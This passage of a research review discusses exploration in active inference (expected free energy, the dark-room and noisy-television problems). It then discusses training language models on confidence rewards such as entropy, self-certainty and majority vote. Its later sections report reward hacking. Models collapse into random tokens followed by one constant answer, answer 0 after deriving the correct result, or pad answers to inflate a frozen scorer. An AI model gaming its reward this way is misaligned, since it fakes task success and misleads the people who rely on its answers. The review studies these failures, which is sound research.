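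That last step moves the difficulty to explaining what sets the precision. Junker and colleagues insist that the agent can't adjust it as it sees fit, because that would bring desire back in. They also describe a dilemma from another of Klein's papers. To make a thirsty animal drink, the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" has to withstand long periods without water, but an animal that finds the water contaminated ought to revise it at once. Writing exceptions into the prediction would require a list covering nearly every situation the animal might meet, and as Sun and Firestone note, nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. An agent with separate desires has an easier time because it can keep its beliefs about water and thirst and prefer a different drink.

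Sims looks for fixed expectations in the body itself. Many of the expectations that matter are specific to one species, such as a cave animal's preference for the dark, so he thinks animals are unlikely to learn them from surroundings they share with other species. If they are innate but the brain stores them like any other belief, nothing would stop prediction errors from changing them. An expectation built into a physical process such as metabolism would avoid this problem. His example is the daily clock of cyanobacteria, which carry out photosynthesis by day and fix nitrogen by night. Phosphate from photosynthesis at the wrong hour resets the clock, but the cell itself generates the rhythm of roughly 24 hours, which continues without outside cues. A stretch of darkness therefore doesn't teach the cell to stop expecting day. The frozen reference model in language-model training likewise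 doesn't change with experience.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, question why expectations should track experience. They use a simulated agent to argue that the paradox arises mainly from an old assumption in cognitive science that agents should have accurate models of the world. Without that assumption, an expectation can work like a thermostat's set temperature, which stays the same even when the room stays cold. The agent is then under no pressure to revise its expectations to match experience, though someone still has to choose them.

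If an agent learns its preferences from experience, the old problem returns. Sims quotes Gershman and Daw, who ask whether a person who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be an improbable state for her. He answers that a deeper expectation of having enough to eat would make her accept it, but this again relies on an expectation that a life of poverty has not changed. The agents in simulations by Sajid and colleagues (2021), which Junker and colleagues discuss, had no such deeper expectation. They first explored, then learned to prefer the outcomes they observed most often, and finally sought those outcomes out. When they ran into obstacles more often than they reached the goal, they learned to prefer the obstacles.

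## Does valuing information answer the objection?

Prior preferences can explain why an agent leaves the dark room, but not why it explores once outside. In their reply to Sun and Firestone, Seth and colleagues argued that agents also act to gain information. *Active inference*, the part of Friston's theory that deals with action, combines preferences and information in one quantity, the *expected free energy*.

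### Expected free energy

Ordinary free energy measures how well an agent's beliefs fit the observations it has already made. To choose between plans, the agent has to score observations that it has not made yet. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, therefore describe two objectives. The agent perceives by minimizing free energy and acts by minimizing expected free energy. In the form that Furutanpey and Dustdar give, with simpler notation, the expected free energy G of a plan is the negative sum of three terms:

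G = − preference satisfaction − information about hidden states − information about parameters

- preference satisfaction = E[ log P_pref(o) ]
- information about hidden states = E[ KL( Q(x given o) ‖ Q(x) ) ]
- information about parameters = E[ KL( Q(θ given o, x) ‖ Q(θ) ) ]

E[ ] is an average over everything the agent expects to happen under the plan, and Q stands for the agent's beliefs. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, and the agent favors the plan with the lowest G.

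P_pref encodes the agent's prior preferences, so the first term is the negative of the average surprise of the expected observations under those preferences. The second term measures how far the next observation would move the agent's belief about a hidden state x, which is some present fact such as where the food is. The third does the same for the parameters θ, which are the lasting regularities in the agent's model, such as how often a signal is right. The last two terms make up the *epistemic value* of a plan. Neither can be negative, so information never makes a plan less attractive.

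### A cue and a dark corner

Suppose food is equally likely to be in the left or right arm of a maze. A lamp in a side passage shows red if the food is on the left and green if it is on the right. The agent can look at the lamp or sit in a dark corner. It has no preference among the three possible observations (red, green and dark), so P_pref gives each a probability of 1/3.

| | Average surprise relative to preferences | Information about the food | G |
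|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corner | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Lamp | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |

Seeing either color moves the agent from a probability of 1/2 to certainty, which is a KL divergence of 1 bit. In the corner, the agent is already certain what it will observe, so its beliefs don't change. It therefore goes to the lamp. After one look, the lamp gives no further information, and the agent's preference for food takes it to the correct arm.

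The third term matters if the agent doesn't know the color code. Suppose red is equally likely to mean left or right, the food moves every night and the code never changes. On the first day, seeing red doesn't help the agent predict where the food is, so the second term is zero. But the agent would learn the code from seeing both the color and the food's location, so the third term is 1 bit. Once the agent has learned the code, the third term drops to zero and the lamp gives 1 bit of information about the food every morning.

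If the food then stops moving, the agent soon has nothing left to learn. Both information terms are zero everywhere, so only preferences distinguish plans. An agent that prefers food still goes to the arm, but one without preferences gives every plan the same G. Unlike the original agent in the two-room example, it is not drawn to the dark corner, but it has no reason to leave the corner either and will stay there if there is any penalty for moving.

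A changing world only partly solves this. If the food keeps moving, the agent without preferences has a reason to read the lamp every morning, but no reason to then go to the food.

### Does the information term follow from minimizing surprise?

Friston could still claim that avoiding surprise is the only principle he needs if epistemic value followed from it. The usual argument is that an agent that always minimizes free energy must expect its plans to minimize free energy in the future, since otherwise it would not be that kind of agent. The agent doesn't know its future observations, so it has to average over them, which supposedly gives the expected free energy.

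Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the last step. They keep the form of ordinary free energy, average it over future observations, and get a different quantity, the *free energy of the future* (FEF). Leaving out the parameters, the two compare as follows:

FEF = E[ log Q(x given o) − log P_pref(o, x) ]

G = E[ log Q(x) − log P_pref(o, x) ]

P_pref(o, x) is the agent's model of the world, tilted toward the observations it prefers. The formulas differ only in whether they use the agent's belief after the observation or before it. Each splits into two parts:

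FEF = − E[ log P_pref(o given x) ] + information gain

G = − E[ log P_pref(o) ] − information gain

Information gain has opposite signs in expected free energy and the free energy of the future. It increases the free energy of the future, just as moving beliefs far from the prior increases ordinary free energy. Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that its epistemic value is there by construction.

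Their second argument is based on bounds. Like ordinary free energy, the free energy of the future is an upper bound on surprise, because it equals the expected surprise plus any error in the agent's inference. The expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain, and it usually lies below the expected surprise, so lowering it can widen the gap between them. In the example, the expected free energy G at the lamp is 0.58 bits, while the expected surprise is 1.58 bits.

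According to Millidge and colleagues, an agent that minimizes the free energy of the future tries to explore as little as possible. The example suggests that this claim is too strong. If the agent's inference is exact, the free energy of the future equals the expected surprise, which is 1.58 bits at both the lamp and the corner. Learning adds 1 bit at the lamp, but the other term is 1 bit lower there, so the agent is indifferent between the two. Their main point still holds, since the agent has no reason to prefer the lamp.

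A defender could reply that the information gain disappears as the agent learns, so the bound holds in the long run. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument. But they point out that it is the standard justification for any exploration bonus, which hurts at first and helps later, and that it does not derive the bonus from surprise. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) also concedes that expected free energy lacks the general form of free energy.

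As a replacement they propose minimizing the KL divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, generalize the idea by comparing two ways of pursuing the same preferences:

evidence objective: maximize E[ log P_pref(o) ]

divergence objective: minimize KL( Q(o) ‖ P_pref(o) )

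The evidence objective is the same as minimizing average surprise, and it leads the agent to concentrate on its most preferred observation. The divergence objective subtracts the entropy of the agent's observations from that average surprise, so it favors a wide range of outcomes and also encourages information gain. Under the fixed model, the room with one repeating sound was no more surprising than the room with four, so minimizing surprise gave the agent no reason to leave. The divergence is 2.09 bits in the monotonous room and only 0.09 in the varied one. An agent that minimizes divergence therefore leaves the monotonous room, but it is no longer minimizing surprise alone.

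### Later derivations

One group of defenses starts from physics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) treats expected free energy as a "fairly universal objective function" for the most likely paths of a system. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues assume that the course of events around an organism fully determines everything it senses and does. They prove that for such "precise agents", a course of action is more probable the lower its expected free energy.

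Da Costa and colleagues define an agent's preferences as the distribution over future events and observations given its history, and their result depends on this definition. They note that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some set of preferences. An animal that never leaves a dark corner would also fit this description, with a preference for the corner. The derivation can describe a curious animal without explaining why it is curious.

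Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, found a problem with the definition of expected free energy. Researchers write it in four ways and often treat them as equivalent. One root definition yields all four, but nobody has proposed a justification for it, and it rules out many preferences. For example, if a food detector is wrong one time in ten, it signals food at most 90 percent of the time in any state of the world, so the agent cannot prefer that it signal food 99 percent of the time. A second root definition has a known justification but yields only two of the four forms, neither of which separates information gain from preferences.

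Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, offers a more practical defense. In the maze, the fixed plan "lamp, then left" finds the food half the time, and so does "left" without the lamp. An agent that compares fixed plans by preferences alone sees no benefit in the lamp. But an agent that accounts for what it will learn can plan to look first and then choose the arm, and it expects to find the food every time. Decision theorists call the best such strategy *Bayes-optimal*. An agent that follows it values the lamp without any separate information term, because the information leads to food.

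Wei proves that adding epistemic value narrows the gap between the agent with fixed plans and the Bayes-optimal one. On this account, the information term is an approximation that compensates for a shortcoming in planning. It may also leave the agent "distracted" from its rewards. A second lamp that reported an irrelevant coin toss would also be worth 1 bit if the agent's model included the coin.

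In 2026 several researchers tried to restore the link with ordinary free energy by changing the agent's model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, add "epistemic priors", which raise the probability of plans and states from which the agent would learn. They prove that with the right priors, ordinary free energy becomes

F = E[ G ] + complexity + constant

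where the complexity is a cost for changing beliefs. Minimizing free energy then produces information seeking.

They tested this in a T-shaped maze much like the example above. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Two versions without these priors never visited the cue and found the reward 48 and 52 percent of the time. In a second maze, where movements could fail at random, the agent with epistemic priors again succeeded every time, compared with 61 percent for standard expected free energy, which scores fixed plans. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) identifies the same weakness in fixed plans. In a third task, finding a key and opening a door, the agent succeeded 89 percent of the time, but so did one of the versions without epistemic priors. The drive for information added nothing in this task because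 agents come across the key and door simply by moving around.

The mathematics is sound, but it moves the addition from the objective to the model. Nuijten and colleagues choose the priors in order to derive expected free energy, and unlike ordinary priors, these depend on beliefs that the agent is still computing. The comparison also left out a Bayes-optimal planner, which would have visited the cue too. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to more kinds of parameters, again by changing the model and keeping the objective. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) is similarly explicit about its starting point, which is the agent's prior belief that it will follow paths of low expected free energy.

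None of these routes derives epistemic value from minimizing surprise alone. Each adds a new objective, a special prior or a definition of preferences that fits whatever the agent does. Friston's theory therefore needs a second principle to explain exploration, though information may still be a good motive for an agent.

### The noisy television

Designers of learning agents can add a reward for exploration without deriving it from a more basic principle. A simple exploration bonus rewards the agent for *prediction error*, on the theory that the places it predicts badly are the ones it has yet to learn about. But some things stay unpredictable however much the agent learns. An agent in front of a television showing random static may watch forever, because every frame surprises it and brings another reward. This *noisy-television problem* is the reverse of the dark-room problem, in which an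 agent stays where nothing surprises it.

A bonus for information gain avoids the trap, at least in principle, because it subtracts the surprise that learning cannot remove:

information gain = H(o) − E[ H(o given θ) ]

H(o) is the surprise the agent expects now, and the second term is the surprise it would still expect on average if it knew the parameters. For static, the two terms become equal once the agent has learned that the patterns are random.

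The two rooms from the start of the report show the difference. The agent again learns from counts that begin at one, and the unknown parameters are the true frequencies of darkness and the four sounds in each room.

| Observations so far in that room | Information gain, dark room | Information gain, room with sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 20 | 0.10 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 100 | 0.02 bits | 0.03 bits |

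Surprise, by contrast, approaches 0 bits in the dark room and 2 bits in the noisy one, so an agent with a bonus for prediction error settles in the noisy room. An agent with a bonus for information gain explores both, because each visit to one room makes the other relatively more informative. Eventually the agent has little left to learn in either room.

The divergence objective is less safe in this respect. If the agent has no preference among the patterns on the screen, it minimizes the divergence by making its observations as varied as possible, and static is as varied as observations can be.

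Exact information gain is easy to calculate for a few counts but hard for a large neural network, so designers use substitutes. One is disagreement among several learned models, which *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) uses in place of the epistemic value in expected free energy. Faced with static, the models should all come to predict the same average picture, so their disagreement fades while their prediction error stays high. Another substitute is a reward that shrinks each time the agent revisits a state, but then the designer has to decide which states count as the same. If every frame of static counts as a new state, the reward for watching static never shrinks.

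### PRIME

Furutanpey and Dustdar designed PRIME to produce both curiosity and surprise minimization from a single reward, without the switching that Hugessen and colleagues used. In simplified form, its objective for taking action a in state s is

U(s, a) = I(θ; s′) − λ E[ H(s′ given θ) ]

where s′ is the next state, I is the information it is expected to give about the parameters, and λ is a weight, which they set at 0.5. The agent has no preferences, so the first term of expected free energy makes no difference. It also sees the whole grid, so they drop the term for hidden states. The penalty for randomness is their own addition. While the agent still has something to learn, information gain should dominate and make it explore. Once it has learned how a region works, only the penalty remains, and the agent should favor actions with predictable results.

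The working version measures information gain more crudely. It was meant to rely partly on disagreement among five estimates of future reward, but this signal shrank to about one ten-millionth. In practice, the information-gain term comes from a count of how often the agent has taken each action in each situation, defined by the agent's position and the number of butterflies left, if there are any. The count ignores where the butterflies are because the agent can learn nothing from their random movements.

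This choice helps explain PRIME's success in Butterflies, where it caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, more than either RND or SMiRL. Each catch changes the number of butterflies left, which makes every position on the grid count as new. Furutanpey and Dustdar identify this as the main source of novelty in that world. The agent therefore pursues butterflies partly because of what they chose to count as new.

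In Maze, PRIME's best rate of reaching the goal was 79 percent, far above SMiRL's but below RND's 100 percent. PRIME thus worked in both worlds with the same settings, as intended, but so did RND. Neither world has a lasting source of noise, so neither tests whether PRIME can ignore a noisy television.

By the last 20 episodes in Maze, PRIME's success rate had fallen to 4 percent, while an agent trained to reach the goal still succeeded every time in 14 of 15 runs. PRIME's decline is expected given its objective. PRIME had explored the maze thoroughly, so the novelty reward had nearly run out. Nothing in the maze moves at random, so there was almost no noise to avoid. Every action was therefore worth about the same, as in the food example once an agent without preferences has learned everything.

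Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest two ways to use PRIME despite this. A designer can add PRIME's reward to the task reward, giving it less weight as the novelty runs out, or can save the agent at its peak and then train it briefly on the task. In both cases, the task reward supplies the preferences that PRIME leaves out.

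## What happens to language models rewarded for confidence?

A confidence reward depends on how confident a language model is in its answer, not on whether the answer is correct. If the model improves anyway, it is because its confident answers tend to be correct. Researchers usually test this on mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. They use the known answers only to measure accuracy, not to calculate the reward.

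### The four main rewards

Suppose the model answers a prompt with T tokens, y₁ to y_T, and let p_t be its probability distribution over the next token at position t. Three common confidence rewards are:

token entropy: r = −(1/T) Σ H(p_t)

sequence log probability: r = (1/T) Σ log p_t(y_t)

self-certainty: r = (1/T) Σ KL( U ‖ p_t )

The sums run over the positions in the answer, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

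The token-entropy reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one next token at every position. Sequence log probability depends only on the tokens the model sampled. Some researchers call this second reward "trajectory-level entropy", and some don't divide it by the answer's length, T. Leaving out that division favors short answers.

Self-certainty measures how far the model is from giving every token the same probability. Even with a vocabulary of only four tokens, it can rank two distributions in a different order than negative entropy does, though the two measures sound equivalent.

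| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 bits | 0.62 bits |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 2.99 bits |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 1.02 bits | 3.48 bits |

In the last row, the model is evenly split between two tokens, so its entropy is about four times that of the row above. Yet its self-certainty is also higher, because it gives the other two tokens almost no probability. A model can therefore get a high self-certainty reward while keeping more than one likely continuation.

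The majority-vote reward is based on the model's final answers, not its token probabilities. The trainer samples several responses to a problem, finds the most common final answer, and gives 1 to every response that agrees with it and 0 to the rest. If five of eight responses end in 12, two in 15 and one in 20, the five ending in 12 get the reward even if the correct answer is 15. Zuo and colleagues introduced this reward in 2025 under the name "test-time reinforcement learning".

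### Early successes

In May 2025 Agarwal and colleagues published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, which used token entropy and sequence log probability as rewards. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits them with the first study of entropy minimization as a way to train language models after pretraining. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, then tried the token-entropy reward on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model already trained on large amounts of mathematics. Its accuracy on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K rose from 0.265 to 0.830 in 80 steps.

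In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same reward, under the name RENT, to six *instruction-tuned* models (models already trained to follow requests). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 0.762 to 0.823 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 0.110 to 0.270 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for high-school students.

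On every test except GSM8K, however, they trained the models on the test problems themselves, without the answers. This is reasonable for adapting a model to a particular set of problems, but it doesn't show that the model would do better on new ones. On GSM8K, which has separate training problems, five of the six models gained 0.011 or less. The sixth, a Mistral model, rose from 0.381 to 0.492.

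In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual reward in GRPO with self-certainty and called the method Intuitor. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a *base model*, which has had only its initial training on existing text. They used the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the collection from which MATH500 comes. They trained for 58 steps of 128 problems each, so training covered nearly every problem once.

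| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.544 | 0.673 | 0.093 |
| Known answers | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.085 |
| Majority vote | 0.636 | 0.820 | 0.086 |
| Self-certainty | 0.612 | 0.792 | 0.153 |

Rewarding self-certainty improved the model's MATH500 score about three quarters as much as training with known answers to mathematics problems. It also improved the model's programming, which training with known answers did not. Among other models, Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.750 on MATH500 with either method, and OLMo-2 rose from 0.302 to 0.372 with self-certainty and to 0.374 with known answers. The OLMo-2 result matters because its developers have published its training data, whereas critics suspect that Qwen models saw some of the test problems during their initial training.

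Intuitor's gains in math came within the first 10 steps of training, when its version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.618 on MATH500 and 0.811 on GSM8K. Both scores were slightly lower at the end of training, 48 steps later, although programming scores kept rising.

### Longer runs

Zhang and colleagues trained several Qwen models for 80 steps on the same MATH problems. With self-certainty as the reward, the models' accuracy on MATH500 changed as follows.

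| Model | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.526 | 0.496 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.587 | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.532 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.522 | 0.518 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.636 | 0.621 | 0.591 | 0.534 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.630 | 0.646 | 0.656 | 0.670 |

Every model except the mathematics model ended below where it began, and none scored higher after step 20 than at step 20. The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start. On Qwen2.5-3B, training with the other two rewards failed sooner. It had broken down by step 20 with sequence log probability and by step 40 with token entropy. Zhang and colleagues describe such breakdowns as a sudden, drastic fall in answer length.

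The poor result for the instruction-tuned model seems to conflict with RENT, which improved six such models. The difference may arise partly because RENT mostly trained models on the same problems it tested them on. But Zhao and colleagues used separate training problems and still improved an instruction-tuned Llama model from 0.436 to 0.476 on MATH, so instruction tuning doesn't always prevent a gain.

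He, Zuo and colleagues published the most systematic comparison, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, in March 2026. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained the base version of Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. They compared the four rewards above and a fifth, the probability of the whole answer, after tuning the settings for each one separately. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with known answers on three contests. Its reward then kept rising while accuracy fell.

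All five rewards produced a rise and then a fall, but at different speeds. Models trained on self-certainty or majority vote lasted through one pass over the data, about 270 steps, with only gradual decline. Models trained on the other three collapsed sooner, into very short or repetitive answers.

He et al. then looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. Some made a large difference. With majority vote, models that sampled 32 answers per problem collapsed within 180 steps and those that sampled 16 within 220, while a model that sampled 8 lasted the full pass over the data, even though more samples make the vote more reliable. But when they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after nearly four passes. They conclude that the settings determine when a model collapses, not whether it does.

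Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had already seen a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also used majority vote and the DAPO problems, with 32 answers per problem. For the first few hundred steps, accuracy on three contests rose about as fast as in training with known answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about double the starting value, then fell sharply just as the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped.

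Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found a string of essentially random tokens followed by a final answer that was almost the same for every problem. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task. If a model always gives the same answer, every answer matches the majority and earns the full reward. Most of the text was the opposite of confident because the majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer.

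A model that collapses can still write coherent text. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model trained for 846 steps on science problems, with majority vote as the reward. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model worked out the correct mass, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. All its samples agreed on each problem, so it earned the maximum reward both times.

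Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early. A small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when accuracy has peaked, but the method then needs some of the outside information it was meant to work without.

### What the early gains consist of

A model can lose marks on these tests for reasons other than bad mathematics. The grading program looks for the final answer in a box and counts the problem as wrong if the model omits the box or runs out of space before reaching it. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a confidence reward and separated the two kinds of failure on MATH500.

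| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The last total printed, 235, is actually the number of wrong answers.) In the first 20 steps, the number of answers that earned credit rose by 28 while the number of problems the model could solve fell by 2, so the whole improvement came from formatting. Over the next 20 steps, the model had almost no format errors left to correct, and its mathematics got worse.

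One of their examples shows both stages. The problem asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, and the answer is −13x + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the answer after about 2,800 tokens, but then went back and forth over whether to write it as 3 − 13x until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps with the token-entropy reward, it solved the problem and put the result in the box. After 80 steps, it added up the terms in x incorrectly, didn't check, and gave −5x + 3.

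Zhang and colleagues also counted words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which often introduce a check or a change of approach. Qwen3-1.7B used these words over a third less often after 80 steps of training with self-certainty. The researchers argue that a model that uses too many of them never finishes, while one that uses too few sticks with its first idea.

The length limit may also explain an apparent exception. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B improved from 0.591 to 0.788 on MATH500 over 80 steps. In the same run, its score on the 2025 AIME started at 0.500, rose briefly, and then fell to 0.308. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per answer on MATH500 but 20,480 on AIME. Shorter answers help when the token limit is tight, but on harder problems with a generous limit they may mean less reasoning. The AIME set is small, though, so a single problem changes the score by about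 0.04.

To find out whether RENT taught anything beyond format, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for correct format alone. They also tried a random reward, which gave each answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. This followed *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues reported that even meaningless rewards can improve a model's reasoning scores. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tests, with an average over those three and two others.

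| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.906 | 0.762 | 0.110 | 0.502 |
| Correct format | 0.913 | 0.774 | 0.156 | 0.528 |
| Random | 0.910 | 0.774 | 0.156 | 0.528 |
| Self-certainty | 0.929 | 0.783 | 0.200 | 0.555 |
| Majority vote | 0.933 | 0.822 | 0.172 | 0.559 |
| Token entropy (RENT) | 0.911 | 0.823 | 0.270 | 0.577 |

The random reward produced about a third of RENT's average gain, and almost exactly as much as the format reward. Researchers who compare only the scores before and after training can therefore credit confidence with an improvement that nearly any training would bring. The remaining two thirds of the gain suggest that confidence carries useful information, but they come mainly from tests whose problems the model had practiced. On GSM8K, the format reward did better than RENT for three of the six models.

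A random reward doesn't help every model. When Zhao and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with one, its performance fell severely, so Intuitor's gains on that model depended on its reward. Those gains could still come largely from learning to follow instructions, since Zhao and colleagues didn't compare self-certainty with a reward for format alone. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B first scored 0.002 on GSM8K because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Training raised its score to 0.711, but it probably didn't learn arithmetic in 58 steps from problems without answers. Some of the progress in programming has a similar explanation. On one problem, Qwen2.5-3B at first returned only the prompt's placeholder, "YOUR CODE HERE". It started trying to write a program at step 30 and had a correct one at step 40.

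He and colleagues went further and trained a model toward wrong answers. They chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always incorrect, and used majority vote as the reward. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy rose on two contests outside the training set. The model didn't learn the solutions to the training problems. Better formatting would explain the gain, and so would a general shift toward the model's preferred answers, if these are more often right on the contests.

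### How robust is self-certainty?

Zhao and colleagues argue that self-certainty resists reward hacking as long as the model being trained also computes the reward. In one experiment, they had a frozen copy of the original model score the answers instead. Around step 100, the trained model learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to each answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model being trained scored its own answers.

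In training runs of two passes through the data, Qwen2.5-3B reached a similar peak accuracy with rewards based on self-certainty and on token entropy. Accuracy then stayed level with the self-certainty reward but declined steadily with the entropy reward. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with the entropy reward, soon began repeating a single character in response to every prompt.

Zhang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhao and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used the same base model, reward and training problems, but by step 60 their model was already worse than before training. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues gradually reduced the size of the updates over their 58-step run, so the last steps changed the model very little. The two groups also sampled slightly different numbers of answers per problem.

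Zhao and colleagues report several failures of their own. Their original settings caused a "severe behavioral collapse" in larger models, which solved the given problem and then moved on to an unrelated one. Simpler instructions, smaller updates and more samples per problem fixed this. For Qwen2.5-7B, tripling the update size turned a stable run into one that improved briefly and then declined. A Llama base model never rose above its near-zero starting accuracy.

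Self-certainty was the most robust of the confidence rewards that He and colleagues tested. It stayed stable however many answers they sampled, but it improved the model less than the others did. Self-certainty therefore seems safer than entropy, as Zhao and colleagues found. Their stronger claim, that it prevents reward hacking, relies on short runs and carefully chosen settings.

### When training stays stable

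Whether training stays stable depends heavily on the size of the training set. He et al. drew sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained a model on each for 600 steps, using majority vote. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the models began to hack the reward with 512 or more. The researchers repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, and the 32-problem model never collapsed while the 512-problem model always did.

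The stable models trained at least as much as the others. Each step used 32 problems, so the model with the smallest set went through it 600 times. He et al. suggest that a small set teaches a model isolated facts about particular problems without changing its general behavior. In support, they measured a KL divergence from the original model of 0.057 for the 32-problem run and about twice that for the 512-problem run.

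There may also be a simpler reason. Once all the model's answers to a problem agree, they earn equal rewards, so under GRPO the model learns nothing more from that problem. The model trained on 32 problems quickly reached this point on all of them, so the later steps could hardly change it. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the answers still differ.

This makes *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the problems it is about to answer, a natural use for these rewards. He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of a 2023 contest. Its accuracy rose and then leveled off, and it also improved on a different contest. A trained model can even beat the original model's majority vote. On another small set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.1 percent on single answers after majority-vote training, while the original model scored 50.8 percent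 when it took the most common of 1,024 answers.

Mathematics training before the experiment also helps prevent collapse. Zhang et al. found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was still improving at step 80 when rewarded for self-certainty. He et al. rewarded models for matching the majority vote and found that a mathematics version of Qwen and one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model both stayed stable, whereas the sampled answers of the ordinary base and instruction-tuned versions agreed completely by step 180. But mathematics training doesn't guarantee stability. The model that collapsed into random tokens in Shafayat et al.'s experiments was also a Qwen mathematics model, though it was larger than Zhang et al.'s and trained for several times as many steps.

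Given these exceptions, the claim that collapse is inevitable seems too strong. He and colleagues have good evidence that models trained on large training sets eventually collapse, but a model trained on a small set may stop learning before it can collapse.

### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. use the collapse as a measurement tool. They train a model on majority-vote rewards and record the *Model Collapse Step*, the step at which "reward accuracy" drops below 1 percent. Reward accuracy is the share of sampled answers that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the known answer.

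In the earlier example, five samples gave the answer 12, two gave 15 and one gave 20. If the correct answer is 30, the five are wrongly rewarded and the other three correctly get 0, so reward accuracy is 3/8. It is zero on a problem if every sample gives the same wrong answer. It would also be zero if the majority were wrong and all the other samples were right, but that is unlikely to happen on nearly every problem. In practice, a value below 1 percent therefore means that the model's samples almost always give the same answer and that answer is almost always wrong.

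The Model Collapse Step is meant to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. In a test of seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that took longer to collapse gained more from such training. The measure predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's accuracy on one attempt with its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models collapsed within 14 to 195 steps, and the whole test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all of them with known answers.

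A late collapse is thus a sign that the model's confidence was a good guide to correctness before training. Zhang and colleagues had proposed a different predictor, the model's entropy before training. They blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and only blends with fairly high starting entropy improved under self-certainty. In response, He and colleagues object that base models have higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapse sooner. Both findings could be true, because a model with high entropy may have more room to improve in the first few steps but less protection against collapse later.

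He et al. say that the new measure needs no known answers, but it depends on reward accuracy, which is by definition a comparison with known answers. Only the training itself can do without them. The sample is also small, and the seven models' collapse steps fall into two clusters, 14 to 22 and 112 to 195. The test may therefore show that the measure can tell weak candidates from strong ones, without showing that it can rank models of similar quality. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still called it an open question when training without known answers works.

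## Why do confidence rewards drive a model toward certainty?

A confidence reward is highest for answers the model already favors. Training makes those answers more probable, which raises their reward in the next round.

### The feedback loop
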